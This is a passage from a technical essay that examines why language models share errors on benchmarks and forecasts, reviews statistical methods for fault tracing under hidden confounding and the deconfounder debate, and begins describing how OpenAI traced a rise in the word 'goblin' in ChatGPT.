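*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reduced the effect of difficulty by comparing pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong, and counting how often they gave the same wrong answer. For 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% if models picked wrong options at random. For 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33.3% by chance.

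Shared lineage explains part of this agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. But Kim and colleagues' regression still put agreement at about 40% for otherwise average pairs that shared neither. One pair on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, which displays the same data, lists both at 77.99% accuracy. A common underlying model or a duplicated record would explain such a match much better than question difficulty.

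For most pairs, tempting wrong answers could explain much of the agreement. The 33.3% figure assumes that all three wrong options are equally tempting. If one of them drew 75% of the wrong answers and the others 12.5% each, two unrelated models would agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both missed, which is nearly the HELM average. As with difficulty, an option could be tempting in itself or because both models learned the same misconception from their training data.

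The answer key can also be wrong. The Stanford AIMS Lab displays a question about how a court would rule on a law requiring new candidates to collect extra signatures. None of the 71 models gave the listed answer, D. Of the six models whose answers appear on the page, five chose B. The answers alone cannot show whether the models share a misconception about constitutional law or the key is wrong.

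Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, looked for such cases in MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question. All 37 models in his data missed the same 160 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option, and in six of those the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such flaws rare in the test as a whole, so they cannot account for most of the agreement. But they are concentrated in the questions where nearly all the models agree, which are the ones where an investigator would be most tempted to infer a shared fault.

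Errors in the answer key also complicate one of Kim and colleagues' main findings, that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. Suppose that the key is wrong for 2% of a test's questions and that good models all give the true answer to those questions. These questions would make up 10% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 80%, but 40% for a model that scores 95%. Agreement on errors would therefore rise with accuracy even if the models' real mistakes were independent.

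*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on questions from ten families of benchmarks and compared each pair with the other 36 models instead of with random guessing. It used those 36 models to estimate a baseline for how often two wrong answers to the same question would match. A tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key affects those models too, so it raises the baseline as well as the pair's score.

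They then asked whether models that write alike also make the same mistakes. They measured similarity using responses to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts. Two responses count as similar if a compression program shrinks them more when joined than their length and mix of characters would predict. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, pairs with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmark families. The correlation between dissimilarity and shared wrong answers averaged −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12).

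The effect is modest, but it is better evidence that something about the models contributes to their shared errors. Tieman and Markou's baseline does not fully remove difficulty, because it assumes that the questions one model gets wrong are unrelated to the questions the other gets wrong. But every pair answered the same questions, so difficulty alone does not readily explain why pairs that write alike share more errors than pairs that don't. Common training data, a common ancestor and similar fine-tuning (further training that shapes a finished model's behaviour) all remain possible explanations, and Tieman and Markou note that their measure does not identify the mechanism.

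### Errors that share an outcome

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied forecasts instead of test answers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Errors correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 across the three pairs of models, an average of 0.77. The average was 0.78 after he removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise".

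The correlation is much weaker evidence for this than it looks, because every model's error is calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who never read the questions and independently pick random numbers between 0.1 and 0.9 would both be too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. If half of the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.053, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.053) = 0.82.

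Correlating the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not would remove this effect. For the two random forecasters, both correlations would be zero. Spiro reports that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but a comparison with those figures is informative only if they include the outcome in the same way. Kim and colleagues have a similar problem in a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers measured each model's error against a human rating, so any quirk in that rating becomes part of every model's error.

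Metaculus users forecast these events much more accurately than the models did, so the models' errors cannot all come from events that nobody could have predicted. The models may all have lacked the same recent news, since the prompt contained only the question and some background. Spiro also lists overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architecture as possible explanations, but does not try to separate them. He finds that the models' errors across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT. This would make sense if the models had picked up human biases from their training data, but a correlation based on five points is weak evidence.

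### When every model is wrong

Pairwise correlations also do not determine how often three or more models all fail at once, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*. People who combine many models often need to know this frequency, which Chen calls β, because when every model is wrong, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can produce a right one.

His proof uses three models that are each wrong half of the time. In the first case, all three are right on a quarter of the questions, and exactly two are wrong on the rest, with each pair equally likely. This matches the earlier example of alarms driven by three hidden coins. In the second case, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and exactly one is wrong on the rest. In both cases, any two models are wrong together a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the all-wrong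 rate is zero in the first case and 25% in the second.

Estimating the all-wrong rate from pairs therefore requires a further assumption. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a one-factor model, in which model j has a score

Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ

and gives a wrong answer when its score falls below a threshold. U is common to all models and can represent how easy the question is, while ξⱼ is specific to model j. Both follow a normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between any two models' scores. This is a version of the single-factor model behind the tetrad constraints, with a threshold that turns each score into success or failure.

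Chen tested the one-factor model on 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The one-factor model predicted 2.1%, and giving every pair of language models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The one-factor prediction was accurate for two language models, but it fell further short as more were added and was too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67.

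It is easy to use the wrong correlation in this calculation. The correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results averaged 0.53, but producing those results required a correlation of 0.78 between the underlying scores. Using 0.53 as ρ gives a predicted all-wrong rate of 0.16%, which makes the observed rate look 32 times too high. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of his analysis.

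He explains the remaining gap with a common-shock model. With probability π, a question defeats every model, and otherwise each of m models fails independently with probability α₀. The all-wrong rate is then

β = π + (1 − π) × α₀ᵐ

As m grows, the second term vanishes and the all-wrong rate approaches π. In the one-factor model, by contrast, the rate keeps falling towards zero. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, π is the share of inputs with a difficulty of exactly 1.

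The gap shows that all the models fail on more questions than they would if difficulty were normally distributed. It does not show that they share a defect, because one source with a different distribution could still account for all the failures. Lineage is not a promising explanation, since in a smaller pool of 15 models the gap remained when Chen kept only one model from each provider. The error correlation was 0.53 within a provider and 0.46 between providers on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

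Errors in the answer key or the grading are harder to dismiss. Every model failed the same 17 of the 330 problems, about ten more than the one-factor model predicts. If the key were wrong or the grader rejected correct answers on ten of those 17, the errors would account for the whole gap. The grader accepted only 83.6% of the best model's answers, which is surprisingly low on school competition problems for a pool that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. An earlier version of the grader had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

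Chen's programming test is more convincing on this point because he kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models failed the same five of the 63 problems (7.9%), about three times the one-factor prediction. With wrong answer keys largely excluded, the main explanations left are difficulty and gaps in shared training, although the result depends on only five problems.

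### The same questions in another format

Chen also compared two formats of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With multiple-choice options, the 52 models were not all wrong on any of the 130 questions. He then removed the options and had 18 models write answers, which a panel of five language models graded. All 18 were wrong on 10 (12.7%) of the 79 questions with complete results. The 11 models that answered in both formats averaged 66% accuracy with options and 51% without.

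Guessing explains much of this difference. If 18 models guessed independently among four options on questions that none of them could answer, they would all be wrong on only about one question in 180. The models could therefore all lack the same knowledge and still have an all-wrong rate near zero on a multiple-choice test. To find shared gaps, an engineer should use questions that a model cannot get right by luck.

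The questions stayed the same, so their subject matter cannot explain the change, but the size of the effect depends on the grading. The all-wrong rate was 24.1% when all five judges had to agree that an answer was right, and 3.8% when one judge was enough. Judges can also share errors, and some questions may become ambiguous without their options. The format is itself a common cause, because it can make many models fail or succeed together while their knowledge stays the same.

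### Failures with nested labels

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, traced a strong correlation to the labels. The agents examine network traffic in two stages, first sorting it into broad categories such as denial-of-service attacks and then identifying the attack technique. A stage fails if its set of plausible labels omits the true one. Li first measured an average correlation of 0.78 between failures at the two stages, which looked like evidence of a shared weakness.

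He then found that for all 20,958 samples he checked, the technique label was just another name for the broad category. The agents were in effect answering one question twice. This is the problem of overlapping definitions, but Li also works out how much correlation it can create when the labels are not identical. Suppose that every failure on the broad category is also a failure on the finer label. If the broad stage fails with probability p and the fine stage with a probability r that is at least as large, the correlation is

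√[p(1 − r) / (r(1 − p))]

With failure rates of 5% and 8%, for example, this gives a correlation of 0.78 even though the stages share no weakness. If the two rates are equal, the correlation is 1.

Li replaced the second stage with a separate task, identifying which of four variants of an attack had occurred. The average correlation across six models and two datasets fell to 0.30. It was near zero on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, so the relabelling explained the whole correlation only on the first.

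### Separating difficulty from the model

To explain the remaining correlation, Li compared three ways of pairing the stages: the same model for both stages, different models on the same traffic, and the same model with the second stage's samples shuffled. On the dataset where a correlation remained, the correlations were 0.513, 0.509 and 0.006, respectively. Switching models barely changed the correlation, but shuffling removed it, so it depended on both stages receiving the same sample.

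The reasoning extends Eckhardt and Lee's result to two tasks. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the probabilities of failure at the two stages for a sample of a given difficulty. If two different models fail independently once the difficulty is known, then

covariance between different models = covariance of μ₁ and μ₂

covariance within one model = covariance of μ₁ and μ₂ + average covariance at fixed difficulty

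Subtracting one from the other leaves the part that comes from using the same model twice. Li estimated this part at 0.0002 (95% interval −0.0057 to 0.0053), out of a total covariance of about 0.018. Most of the correlation therefore does not depend on using one model for both stages, although the interval allows a contribution of up to about 30%.

Li attributes the rest to difficult samples. But he fine-tuned all six models on the same kinds of labelled traffic, so a gap in that training data would also make different models fail on the same samples. A mislabelled sample would have the same effect. His method separates what is specific to one model from what all the models have in common, so it can't distinguish shared training from difficulty. That would require models trained on different data.

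An engineer can use the same method on the monitor's alarms by also sending each day's questions to a second server. Suppose the second server runs the same model, has the same alarm rates and develops serving faults independently of the first. The covariance between the coding and translation alarms is 0.0160 when both come from the same server. It is 0.0106 when they come from different servers, because only the hard questions affect both servers. Hard questions therefore account for about two-thirds of the same-server covariance, and the serving fault accounts for the remaining third.

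The second server also helps the engineer diagnose a particular day. After four alarms on the first server, the probability that it has a fault is 0.51. If the same questions raise no alarms on the second server, the probability rises to 0.85, and if they raise all four there too, it falls to 0.16. These figures are correct only if the servers' faults are independent. If both servers had received the same faulty update, all eight alarms could fire on a day with ordinary questions, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the questions were hard.

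## How hidden confounding misleads fault tracing

Once an engineer is confident that something has broken, she uses fault tracing, also known as root cause analysis, to find the component responsible. She compares records from normal operation with records from the period of failure. This is difficult because a component can start failing more often either because it broke or because it depends on another component that broke.

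Suppose a model writes a script in its coding task and runs it in its tool-use task. Let X be 1 when the script is faulty, and let Y be 1 when the tool-use task fails. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that gives its probabilities for each state of its direct causes. A mechanism shift is a change in that rule. In this literature, a root cause is a variable whose own mechanism has shifted, rather than one that only passes on a disturbance.

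The standard approach pools the normal and anomalous records and adds a node F to the network, with the value 0 for normal records and 1 for anomalous ones. F has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism shifted, and no arrows lead into it. Finding the root causes then means finding which variables F points to.

Suppose that 5% of scripts are faulty before a software update and 60% are faulty afterwards. Both before and after the update, the tool-use task fails on 50% of runs with a faulty script and 5% of runs with a sound one. Over all runs, tool-use failures rise from 7% to 32%, so an engineer who looked at each component separately would suspect both. But the tool-use failure rate did not change for either kind of script, so tool-use failure (Y) is independent of the update (F) given whether the script is faulty (X), and F needs no arrow to Y. The rate of faulty scripts did change,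 and X has no other recorded cause that could explain it, so F must have an arrow to X, and the coding component is the only root cause.

### One broken component or two

This reasoning fails if an unobserved variable influences both X and Y. Suppose that 10% of runs use unusually hard questions and the monitor does not record which. Before the update, 40% of scripts are faulty on hard runs and 5% on ordinary ones. After it, 60% are faulty on both. The tool-use mechanism stays the same throughout. With a faulty script, tool use fails on 80% of hard runs and 50% of ordinary ones, and with a sound script, on 40% and 5%. The engineer's records then show these rates:

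| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty scripts | 8.5% | 60% |
| Tool-use failures with a faulty script | 64% | 53% |
| Tool-use failures with a sound script | 7.3% | 8.5% |

Tool use now appears to have changed even among runs with the same script state. Before the update, 47% of faulty scripts came from hard runs. Afterwards only 10% did, because the broken coding component also produces faulty scripts on ordinary questions. Runs with a faulty script are therefore easier on average than before, and tool use fails on fewer of them. X is a common effect of F and difficulty, so conditioning on X makes F and difficulty dependent, and difficulty affects Y. A conditional independence test would therefore lead to a false arrow from F to Y.

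The engineer can't fix this by collecting more records, because a different system would produce the same ones. In that system, difficulty affects neither component, and the update changed both, shifting the tool-use mechanism from the rates in the first column to those in the second. The records therefore fit {X} and {X, Y} equally well as the set of root causes. Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this confounded pair in *Beyond Conditional Independence* to show why fault tracing needs more than independence tests.

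### The instrumental inequality

Some records do settle the matter. If only X broke, F is what statisticians call an instrument for the effect of X on Y: it affects X, it affects Y only through X, and it is independent of the hidden causes that X and Y share. For variables that are always 0 or 1, Judea Pearl showed that the records must then satisfy

P(X = x, Y = y | F = 0) + P(X = x, Y = 1 − y | F = 1) ≤ 1

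for every combination of x and y, which gives four inequalities in all.

If the tool-use component did not break, the two probabilities in the inequality can't add up to more than 1. Hidden factors such as difficulty determine whether tool use would succeed in each run if the script were sound, and the update leaves the proportions of runs that would succeed and fail unchanged. These proportions add up to 100%. The first probability in the inequality (with x = 0 and y = 0) can't exceed the proportion that would succeed, and the second can't exceed the proportion that would fail.

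Now suppose that before the update, the script was sound and tool use succeeded on 90% of runs. If the tool-use mechanism stayed the same, tool use could fail with a sound script on at most 10% of runs. After the update, the script is sound and tool use fails on 30% of runs. The two proportions, 0.90 and 0.30, sum to 1.20, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the tool-use mechanism must have shifted, however strongly difficulty or any other hidden variable affects both components.

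The inequality can hold even when the update has broken a component. In the table above, the largest of the four sums is 0.88. If the update had also broken tool use, so that it failed on 35% of runs with a sound script instead of 8.5%, the largest sum would be 0.99, and the inequality would still hold. It has little power here because only 40% of scripts are sound after the update, so few runs could reveal the change.

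### Why a larger set of faults always fits

If one set of broken components can explain the records, so can every larger set that contains it. Rahman and colleagues prove this by giving each added component a new mechanism identical to its old one. An arrow from F allows a mechanism to change but doesn't require it to, so adding an arrow never makes the fit worse.

Comparing normal and anomalous records can prove that a component broke, but not that it was the only one that broke. An engineer who names a single root cause because {X} fits also assumes that the smallest explanation is the right one. That explanation is a sensible place to start repairs, but she would have to test tool use separately to establish that it is sound, for example with scripts known to work.

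The number of root causes can also differ from the number of hidden sources. If the serving fault H is not recorded, the graph omits it, and F, which affects the four tasks through H, has an arrow to each task instead. All four tasks then count as root causes even though only one thing broke. A correct list of four root causes could therefore reflect either four separate faults or one hidden source.

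### Searching for models that fit

Real systems have many components that can take more than two values, and the constraints on their records are hard to list, let alone test one by one. Rahman and colleagues propose RCA-DCM, a method that avoids listing them. It represents each mechanism with a neural network and feeds the same random noise to components that share a hidden cause. To test a component, it trains one model on the normal records and another on the anomalous ones. Both models must use the same network for that component, but their other networks may differ. If no such pair of models can reproduce both sets of records, the component must have broken. A system with 20 components needs 20 of these tests, whereas checking every possible subset of components would take about a million.

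If a pair of models does reproduce both sets, the component may still have broken. Limited data and imperfect training leave some mismatch for every component, so RCA-DCM ranks components by the size of the mismatch. Rahman and colleagues prove that it ranks all the root causes first if the mismatch each would have with unlimited data is more than twice the sampling error. A broken tool-use component whose records satisfy all four instrumental inequalities doesn't meet this condition, because a model in which it never broke fits perfectly.

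The method needs a causal graph that includes the double-headed arrows for hidden common causes, and a clean division between normal and anomalous records. It also assumes that the hidden variables have the same distribution in both periods. If the questions happened to become harder in the week of the update, RCA-DCM would flag the coding component as the root cause even if that component's mechanism had not changed.

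Rahman and colleagues compared RCA-DCM with five other methods. BARO and NSigma rank components by how much their measurements changed, while RCD, RCG and CIRCA use tests based on causal graphs. The scores below are the share of cases in which the true root causes took the top places in the ranking:

| Test | RCA-DCM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, weaker hidden confounding | 99% | 91% |
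| Simulation, stronger hidden confounding | 84% | 65% |
| Light tunnel, root cause recorded | 88% | 100% |
| Light tunnel, root cause hidden | 87% | 73% |
| Sock Shop | 88% | 75% |
| Online Boutique | 78% | 71% |

The simulations had six recorded variables, three of them root causes, and four hidden variables. Sock Shop and Online Boutique are replica web shops built from many small services, and each had 125 injected faults. For the shops, RCA-DCM received a graph in which any service might affect the service under test and all of them shared a hidden cause, while RCG and CIRCA received the true graph of which services call which. On Online Boutique, RCA-DCM's lead over the two closest methods was too small to rule out chance.

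The light tunnel is a physical apparatus with a known causal graph, and hiding the broken part there resembles the case of the unobserved serving fault. To score a success, a method had to name all the recorded variables that the hidden part directly influenced, of which there were between one and seven. When there were several, RCA-DCM succeeded in 63% of cases and the best other method in 25%. These percentages imply that there were at most 16 such cases out of 52. In the others, the hidden part influenced only one recorded variable, so it did not confound anything. The light tunnel therefore provides less evidence about hidden confounding than the overall score of 87% suggests. (The paper's abstract gives this score as 84.6%.)

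The scoring also measures only how well RCA-DCM ranks possible causes, not how well it determines the number of faults. For a case with three root causes, it checks whether they occupy the first three places, but an engineer with a ranked list doesn't know whether to stop after one, two or three.

RCA-DCM also needs many anomalous records. In simulations with 1,000 normal and 1,000 anomalous records, it succeeded in 63% of cases and BARO in 39%. With only 100 anomalous records, RCA-DCM fell to 27%, below BARO's 35%. A monitor that checks each task once a day would need over ten years to collect 100 records of a fault present seven days a year, so the engineer would have to run the tests much more often while the fault lasts. RCA-DCM was also slower, taking about 41 seconds for each set of records in a simulation with 12 variables, compared with 0.4 seconds for RCD, though the delay hardly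 matters if it prevents the engineer from replacing the wrong component.

Wrongly adding arrows to the graph gives the model more ways to explain the records, so it may need fewer broken components to explain them. Wrongly removing arrows may mean it needs more. In one example, the true root causes are W and X. If the graph has too few arrows, Z must also have broken, whereas if it has too many, W alone is enough to explain some records. When Rahman and colleagues added 50% more arrows of both kinds to the graph in the stronger-confounding simulation, accuracy did not change significantly. Deleting half the arrows of each kind lowered it to 76%. An engineer who is unsure whether two components share a hidden cause is therefore less likely to identify a working component as broken if she includes the double-headed arrow, although she may then miss a broken one.

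### Learning the graph from the records

PAG-RCA (Caetano, Arone and Maciel, 2026, *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs*) is intended for engineers who don't have a causal graph. It first pools the normal and anomalous records, adds F as an extra variable, and learns a graph from the conditional independences. The algorithm allows for hidden common causes, and it puts a circle at the end of an edge when it cannot determine from the records whether an arrowhead belongs there. An edge with a circle at coding and an arrowhead at tool use means that tool use does not cause coding failures, but leaves open whether coding affects tool use or the two share a hidden cause.

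The method then scores each component by how much the failure changes its distribution, given the variables that might be its direct causes. If the graph and records determine this change, PAG-RCA calculates it exactly. Otherwise it calculates a lower and an upper bound on each probability during normal operation and during the failure. The score is the larger of the difference between the lower bounds and the difference between the upper bounds. PAG-RCA can therefore rank every component, even if its effect is not identifiable. However, a positive score does not prove that anything changed. If a component's failure probability lies between 0.1 and 0.4 in normal operation and between 0.3 and 0.5 during the failure, its score is 0.2, but the true probability could be 0.35 in both periods.

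Caetano and colleagues assume faithfulness and a single root cause. Their score also doesn't solve the problem of the confounded pair. Nothing influences F, so setting it from outside gives the same probabilities as observing it. For tool use, the exact score therefore compares failure rates before and after the update for a given state of the script. Those rates changed from 64% to 53% even though tool use was not broken, so a component that did break but changed only slightly could rank below it.

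In tests on simulated networks with 100 variables, PAG-RCA did about as well as a method that knew the true graph. In simulations of cascading blackouts, it gave the top rank to the line that failed first in 48% of cases on a smaller power grid and 43% on a larger one, compared with 46% and 21% for the best other methods.

The Sock Shop results, which cover only memory leaks, are mixed. PAG-RCA ranked the faulty service first in all the shopping cart cases, 60% of the catalogue and orders cases, 20% of the payment cases and none of the user account cases. Caetano and colleagues write that for payment and user accounts, where the effects were not identifiable, the bounds still put the root cause in the top three. Their table supports this for user accounts, where the root cause was in the top three in every case, but not for payment, where it was in the top three in only 20% of cases, compared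 with 80% for each of the other three methods. The scores suggest only about five cases per service. BARO ranked the right service first in 16% of memory leaks in these tests but 48% in the tests by Rahman and colleagues, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that such methods could also trace failures in teams of language-model agents. Neither paper tested this, and neither used an unplanned failure whose cause engineers had found.

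### Hidden causes across environments

Both methods allow for hidden confounding but don't establish whether a particular pair of components has it. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) reports that a single dataset generally cannot settle this, but data from many environments can. An environment is a setting with its own probabilities but the same causal graph as the others, such as one hospital in a multi-hospital study or one customer of the company that runs the language model.

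Suppose half of the customers send only ordinary questions, the other half send hard questions half of the time, and the failure rates are those from before the update. Two runs come from the same customer, and the first had a sound script. The probability that tool use failed on the first run is 10.4% if the second run also had a sound script, and 15.6% if the second run had a faulty one. Neither run affects the other, but the faulty script is evidence that this customer sends hard questions, which make tool use more likely to fail. If difficulty affected coding but not tool use, the probability would be 5% in both cases.

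Karlsson and Krijthe prove that this kind of dependence appears exactly when there is hidden confounding, provided the tool-use failure does not cause the faulty script and the mechanisms vary independently across environments. The second condition is harder to meet. If customers with badly configured coding tools also tend to have outdated search tools, a faulty script in one run predicts a tool-use failure in another, even without any difference in difficulty. The test would then indicate a hidden confounder that does not exist at the level of individual runs, although the customers' poor maintenance is a different kind of common cause.

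The coding mechanism or the distribution of the hidden variable must also vary between environments. If every customer sent the same mixture of questions and had the same coding setup, an engineer would learn nothing useful about one run from another. The engineer can check part of this condition by comparing the rate of faulty scripts across customers.

Dependent mechanisms can cause false positives but not false negatives, so Karlsson and Krijthe treat a negative result as the safer one to interpret. This reasoning holds with unlimited data, but each test uses only one pair of runs per environment, so its sample size is the number of environments. They combine the results from many pairs, which helps considerably, but in their simulations the test still often missed confounding when there were few environments. For a company with ten customers, a negative result does not prove that there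 is no hidden confounding.

Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, look for components that change together. If a hidden variable shifts between environments, the average failure rates of the components it influences should change too. For a pair of components, one of their measures uses only the environments in which both mechanisms appear to have shifted, and calculates how strongly the two average failure rates depend on each other.

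Attributing joint shifts to a hidden common cause works only if shifts are rare. Suppose that a hidden variable shifts in 10% of environments and that each of two components also shifts independently in 10%. Both components then appear to shift together in 10.9% of environments, and the hidden variable is responsible for 92% of these joint shifts. If each component shifted independently in half of all environments, the hidden variable would be responsible for only 31% of them. Reddy and Balasubramanian also assume that whenever the hidden variable shifts, everything it influences visibly changes. A serving fault that affected both coding and translation but left the average translation score unchanged would violate this assumption.

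The method can be extended to three or more components to help determine whether there is one source or several. If three components share one hidden cause, knowing the average of the third should reduce the dependence between the first two. But three separate hidden causes, each affecting a different pair, could also make every pair dependent. The extended method excludes such explanations by assuming that when a few hidden variables are enough to explain a pattern, there really are only a few. A result in favour of one source therefore depends partly on this preference for fewer sources, not only on the data.

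Reddy and Balasubramanian's first measure, which relies on interventions, found every confounded pair in simulations with ten variables and 500 records per environment. But only 64% of the pairs it flagged were confounded, the same as with 100 records, so collecting more data in each environment would not have removed the false positives. The researchers did not test their measures on real data, and they note that different measures can give different results for the same pair.

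### A substitute for the hidden cause

A more ambitious proposal is to reconstruct the confounder and then correct for it. Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, imagine a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder because certain actors are cast in action films, which also tend to earn more than comedies. If the producer has no record of genre, she can still see which actors tend to appear together, and this pattern contains information about genre.

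In Wang and Blei's method, the deconfounder, the producer first fits a model in which a latent variable explains all the correlations between actors. She then hides some of the cast data and checks whether the model predicts it well. If it does, she estimates the latent variable for each film and compares films with different casts but similar values of that variable, using it in place of the unrecorded genre.

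The company with the language model has a similar problem if it wants to know how many complaints each kind of failure causes. The serving fault makes all four tasks fail more often and also slows the service, which annoys users even when the answers are right. The deconfounder would use the four correlated failure indicators to estimate the probability of a fault each day, then adjust the complaint figures for that probability.

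Wang and Blei argue that a variable that makes all the causes independent must capture every confounder that affects two or more of them, because any confounder left out would keep those causes correlated. A confounder that affects only one cause creates no such correlation, so they assume that all such confounders are observed. An unobserved group of users who send hard coding questions and also complain readily would violate this assumption. Wang and Blei consider the assumption more plausible with many causes, such as 100,000 genetic variants, than with four.

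D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, showed that even a perfect model of the causes is not generally enough to identify their effects. For example, on days when coding and translation fail but the other two tasks do not, the serving fault has a probability of 0.34. If the company receives complaints on 34% of those days, the complaints might all come on days with the fault or all on days without it, and the records do not determine which.

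This greatly changes the estimated effect. To find out how often these two failures would lead to complaints if someone caused them deliberately, the company has to average over all days, 2% of which have the fault. If complaints occur only on days with the fault, the answer is 2%. If they occur only on days without it, they occur on 0.34 / 0.66 = 52% of the fault-free days with this pattern, and the answer is about 50%. The company's records are consistent with both answers.

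Adding more tasks to the monitor creates a different problem. With enough tasks, the company can tell almost with certainty from the pattern of failures whether the fault is present, so it never sees the same pattern both with and without the fault and has nothing to compare. D'Amour proves that when there is confounding, identifying the effect requires further assumptions about how the causes and the confounder affect the outcome. In a linear example, the data were compatible with effects almost twice as large as the true ones and with effects in the opposite direction, and this range did not shrink as the number of causes grew.

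Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen wrote in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"* (2019) that Wang and Blei's paper had "foundational errors". They object to inferring that causes independent of one another are also independent of everything else that matters for the outcome. They gave a short counterexample in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020). As with the alarms driven by three hidden coins, no two of its three variables are correlated, but any two determine the third. If two of them are the causes and the third is the outcome that a particular combination of causes would produce, the causes are confounded, but the confounding can't be detected from correlations between them.

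Wang and Blei (2019), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply to Ogburn et al.*, denied that there were any such errors. They wrote that their theorems exclude the problematic cases by requiring the causes to determine the substitute confounder exactly, which is possible when there are very many causes. They accepted that the correction makes estimates less precise and that there must be no unobserved confounders that affect only one cause. They also do not recommend the method when the causes influence one another, which would exclude a model whose faulty scripts make its tool-use task fail.

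*Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (Wang and Blei, 2020) then restated the original assumptions and pointed out that the counterexamples did not satisfy them. Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the new assumptions were enough to control for confounding, but called the resulting claim "unsurprising and uncontroversial". They added that it undermined the original theorems. If the causes determine the confounder exactly, some averages in those theorems refer to combinations that can never occur, such as a cause equal to 1 whose square is 10. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes"* (Imai and Jiang, 2019) had raised the same difficulty, though it praised that paper for opening a new line of research.

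The critics are right about the general claim, since records of causes and outcomes alone do not determine the effects. The deconfounder can still work when stronger assumptions are justified. Ogburn and colleagues accept that one of the original theorems is largely correct for a confounder that sorts cases into groups, as long as each cause has the same effect in every group. Geneticists have long used similar methods to correct for shared ancestry. But a substitute calculated from the causes adds no information to them. *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (2020) argues that an ordinary regression on all the causes needs weaker assumptions than the deconfounder.

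In *Comment* (2019), D'Amour remained sceptical of the deconfounder as a source of single estimates but thought its description of shared confounding could help researchers find the range of effects compatible with the data. His earlier paper also recommends measuring proxies, which are variables that the confounder influences. For the serving fault, response times might be one. *Multiple Causes* (2019) develops a related idea, using some causes as proxies when estimating the effects of others.

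The monitor's structure may better suit the reverse arrangement, with one suspected cause and several outcomes. *The Promises of Parallel Outcomes* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2020) shows that an effect can be identifiable despite a hidden confounder if at least three outcomes are independent of one another given the cause and the confounder. The cause could be a new version of the serving software, which the company tends to install on its busiest servers, and the outcomes could be failures on the four tasks. But if the model passed a faulty script from its coding task to its tool-use task, failures on those two tasks would violate the independence assumption, and the engineer would have to leave one of them out.

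## Three incidents in deployed language models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of how they traced unwanted behaviour in their deployed models. Their engineers mostly compared groups of users, matched dates and undid changes. Neither company describes using a causal graph.

### OpenAI's goblins

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The models used these creatures in metaphors, and GPT-5.4 did so even more. The increase could have come from an internet trend, the users, the models' instructions, or their training.

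OpenAI split the responses by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did. An internet fashion should have affected all personalities more evenly. A commenter in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* suggests that the cause was a corrupted environment in which the coding tool Codex had run for 100 days. The split also counts against this explanation, because a fault in Codex would not concentrate the mentions in one ChatGPT personality.

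However, users chose the personality themselves, and fans of fantasy games may both prefer a nerdy assistant and ask about goblins more often. The personality's instructions also called for "playful use of language". The concentration could therefore have come from the users, the instructions or the way OpenAI had trained the personality.

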